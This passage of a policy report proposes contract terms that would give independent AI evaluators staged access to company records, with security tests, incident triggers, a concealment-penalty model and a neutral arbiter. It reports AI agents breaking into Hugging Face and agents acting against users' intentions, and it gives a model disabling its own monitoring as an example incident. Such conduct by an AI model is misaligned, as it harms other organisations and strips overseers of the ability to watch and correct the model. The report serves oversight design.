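Much depends on which reasons for delay the contract accepts. Intellectual property, one of OpenAI's grounds for withholding information from Apollo, would be a poor one, because a company could describe nearly anything in its training records that way. The contract could instead require the company to name the item it wants to protect and show why a secure room or a redaction would not be enough. However, a company facing such a deadline may offer less in the first stage or not sign.

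#### Security tests

A test by hired hackers gives a company evidence about an evaluator's computers and security habits within weeks, although it cannot expose a patient spy. Tests take money and staff time, and evaluators are short of both. METR had fewer than 50 full-time employees in October 2026, and many of its counterparts are smaller. If four companies each required their own test, an evaluator might spend much of its year being tested. One demanding test that all four accepted would take less of both, and would let a new evaluator qualify without knowing anyone at the companies.

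#### Wider access after an incident

After OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, METR proposed that companies log such incidents and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*. A full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. A contract could likewise give researchers access to transcripts and staff at once and to the training data later.

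The contract has to define which incidents are serious enough to open the last stage, for example a model reaching somebody else's computers or disabling its own monitoring. METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 cases in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. If each of them opened the last stage, the earlier stages would serve little purpose.

The Hugging Face attack also shows why the company should not be the only one able to start the process. OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to discover that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. A contract could let the victim of an attack, or the arbiter, declare an incident.

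The investigators also could not query the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and blocked its own researchers from using it. That was a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it prevented the investigators from testing what the model would do in similar situations. METR considers such testing essential. Keeping such a model available in a sealed environment would preserve the evidence, at some risk and expense.

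Automatic access also gives a company a reason to keep quiet. Let *C* be what it loses when an incident opens its records, *p* the chance that a hidden incident comes to light anyway, and *F* the penalty for having hidden it. The company does better to report only if

*pF* > *C*

If *C* is 3 and *p* is 20%, the penalty has to exceed 15, five times the cost of opening up. A law could impose a penalty that large, but a voluntary contract hardly can, because the company can refuse to sign it. Employees who feel safe talking to evaluators would also help by raising *p*.

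#### An arbiter

Transluce can take a dispute directly to the Safety and Security Committee, which is supposed to be independent of OpenAI's management. But the committee belongs to the foundation behind OpenAI, so a sceptical reader has to trust OpenAI's own institutions. Anthropic lets METR object to redactions in public, and readers then have to judge a dispute about material they cannot see.

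A better arbiter would belong to neither side. A state agency that licenses evaluators could do the job if a law gave it the power, or several companies and evaluators could appoint a panel together. The arbiter would have to see some of the disputed material, so one more body would hold the company's secrets. The arbiter would also need to be quick. If the company objected at both stages and the arbiter took 30 days each time, the evaluator would reach the last stage after six months instead of four. By then the length of task would have grown about 2.8 times, still much less than eightfold.

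#### The design applied to the missing monitor

The invented company from the start of this report is a test case for gradual widening. Its evaluator arrived in January but, under that approach, could not read the engineer's March log entry about the missing monitor until May.

With a 60-day deadline, the logs open in early March, so the evaluator can read the entry within days of the incident. If the company objects and loses, the logs open about a month later, still well before May. If the contract lists a disabled monitor as a serious incident, the engineer has to report it the same day, whatever stage the evaluator has reached.

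But an engineer who thinks the program merely crashed will not report anything, and the evaluator will find the entry only by reading the logs with some idea of how many monitors should be running. If the engineer never wrote the entry, no deadline or arbiter can produce it, and the evaluator would have to learn about the monitor by asking the people who were there.
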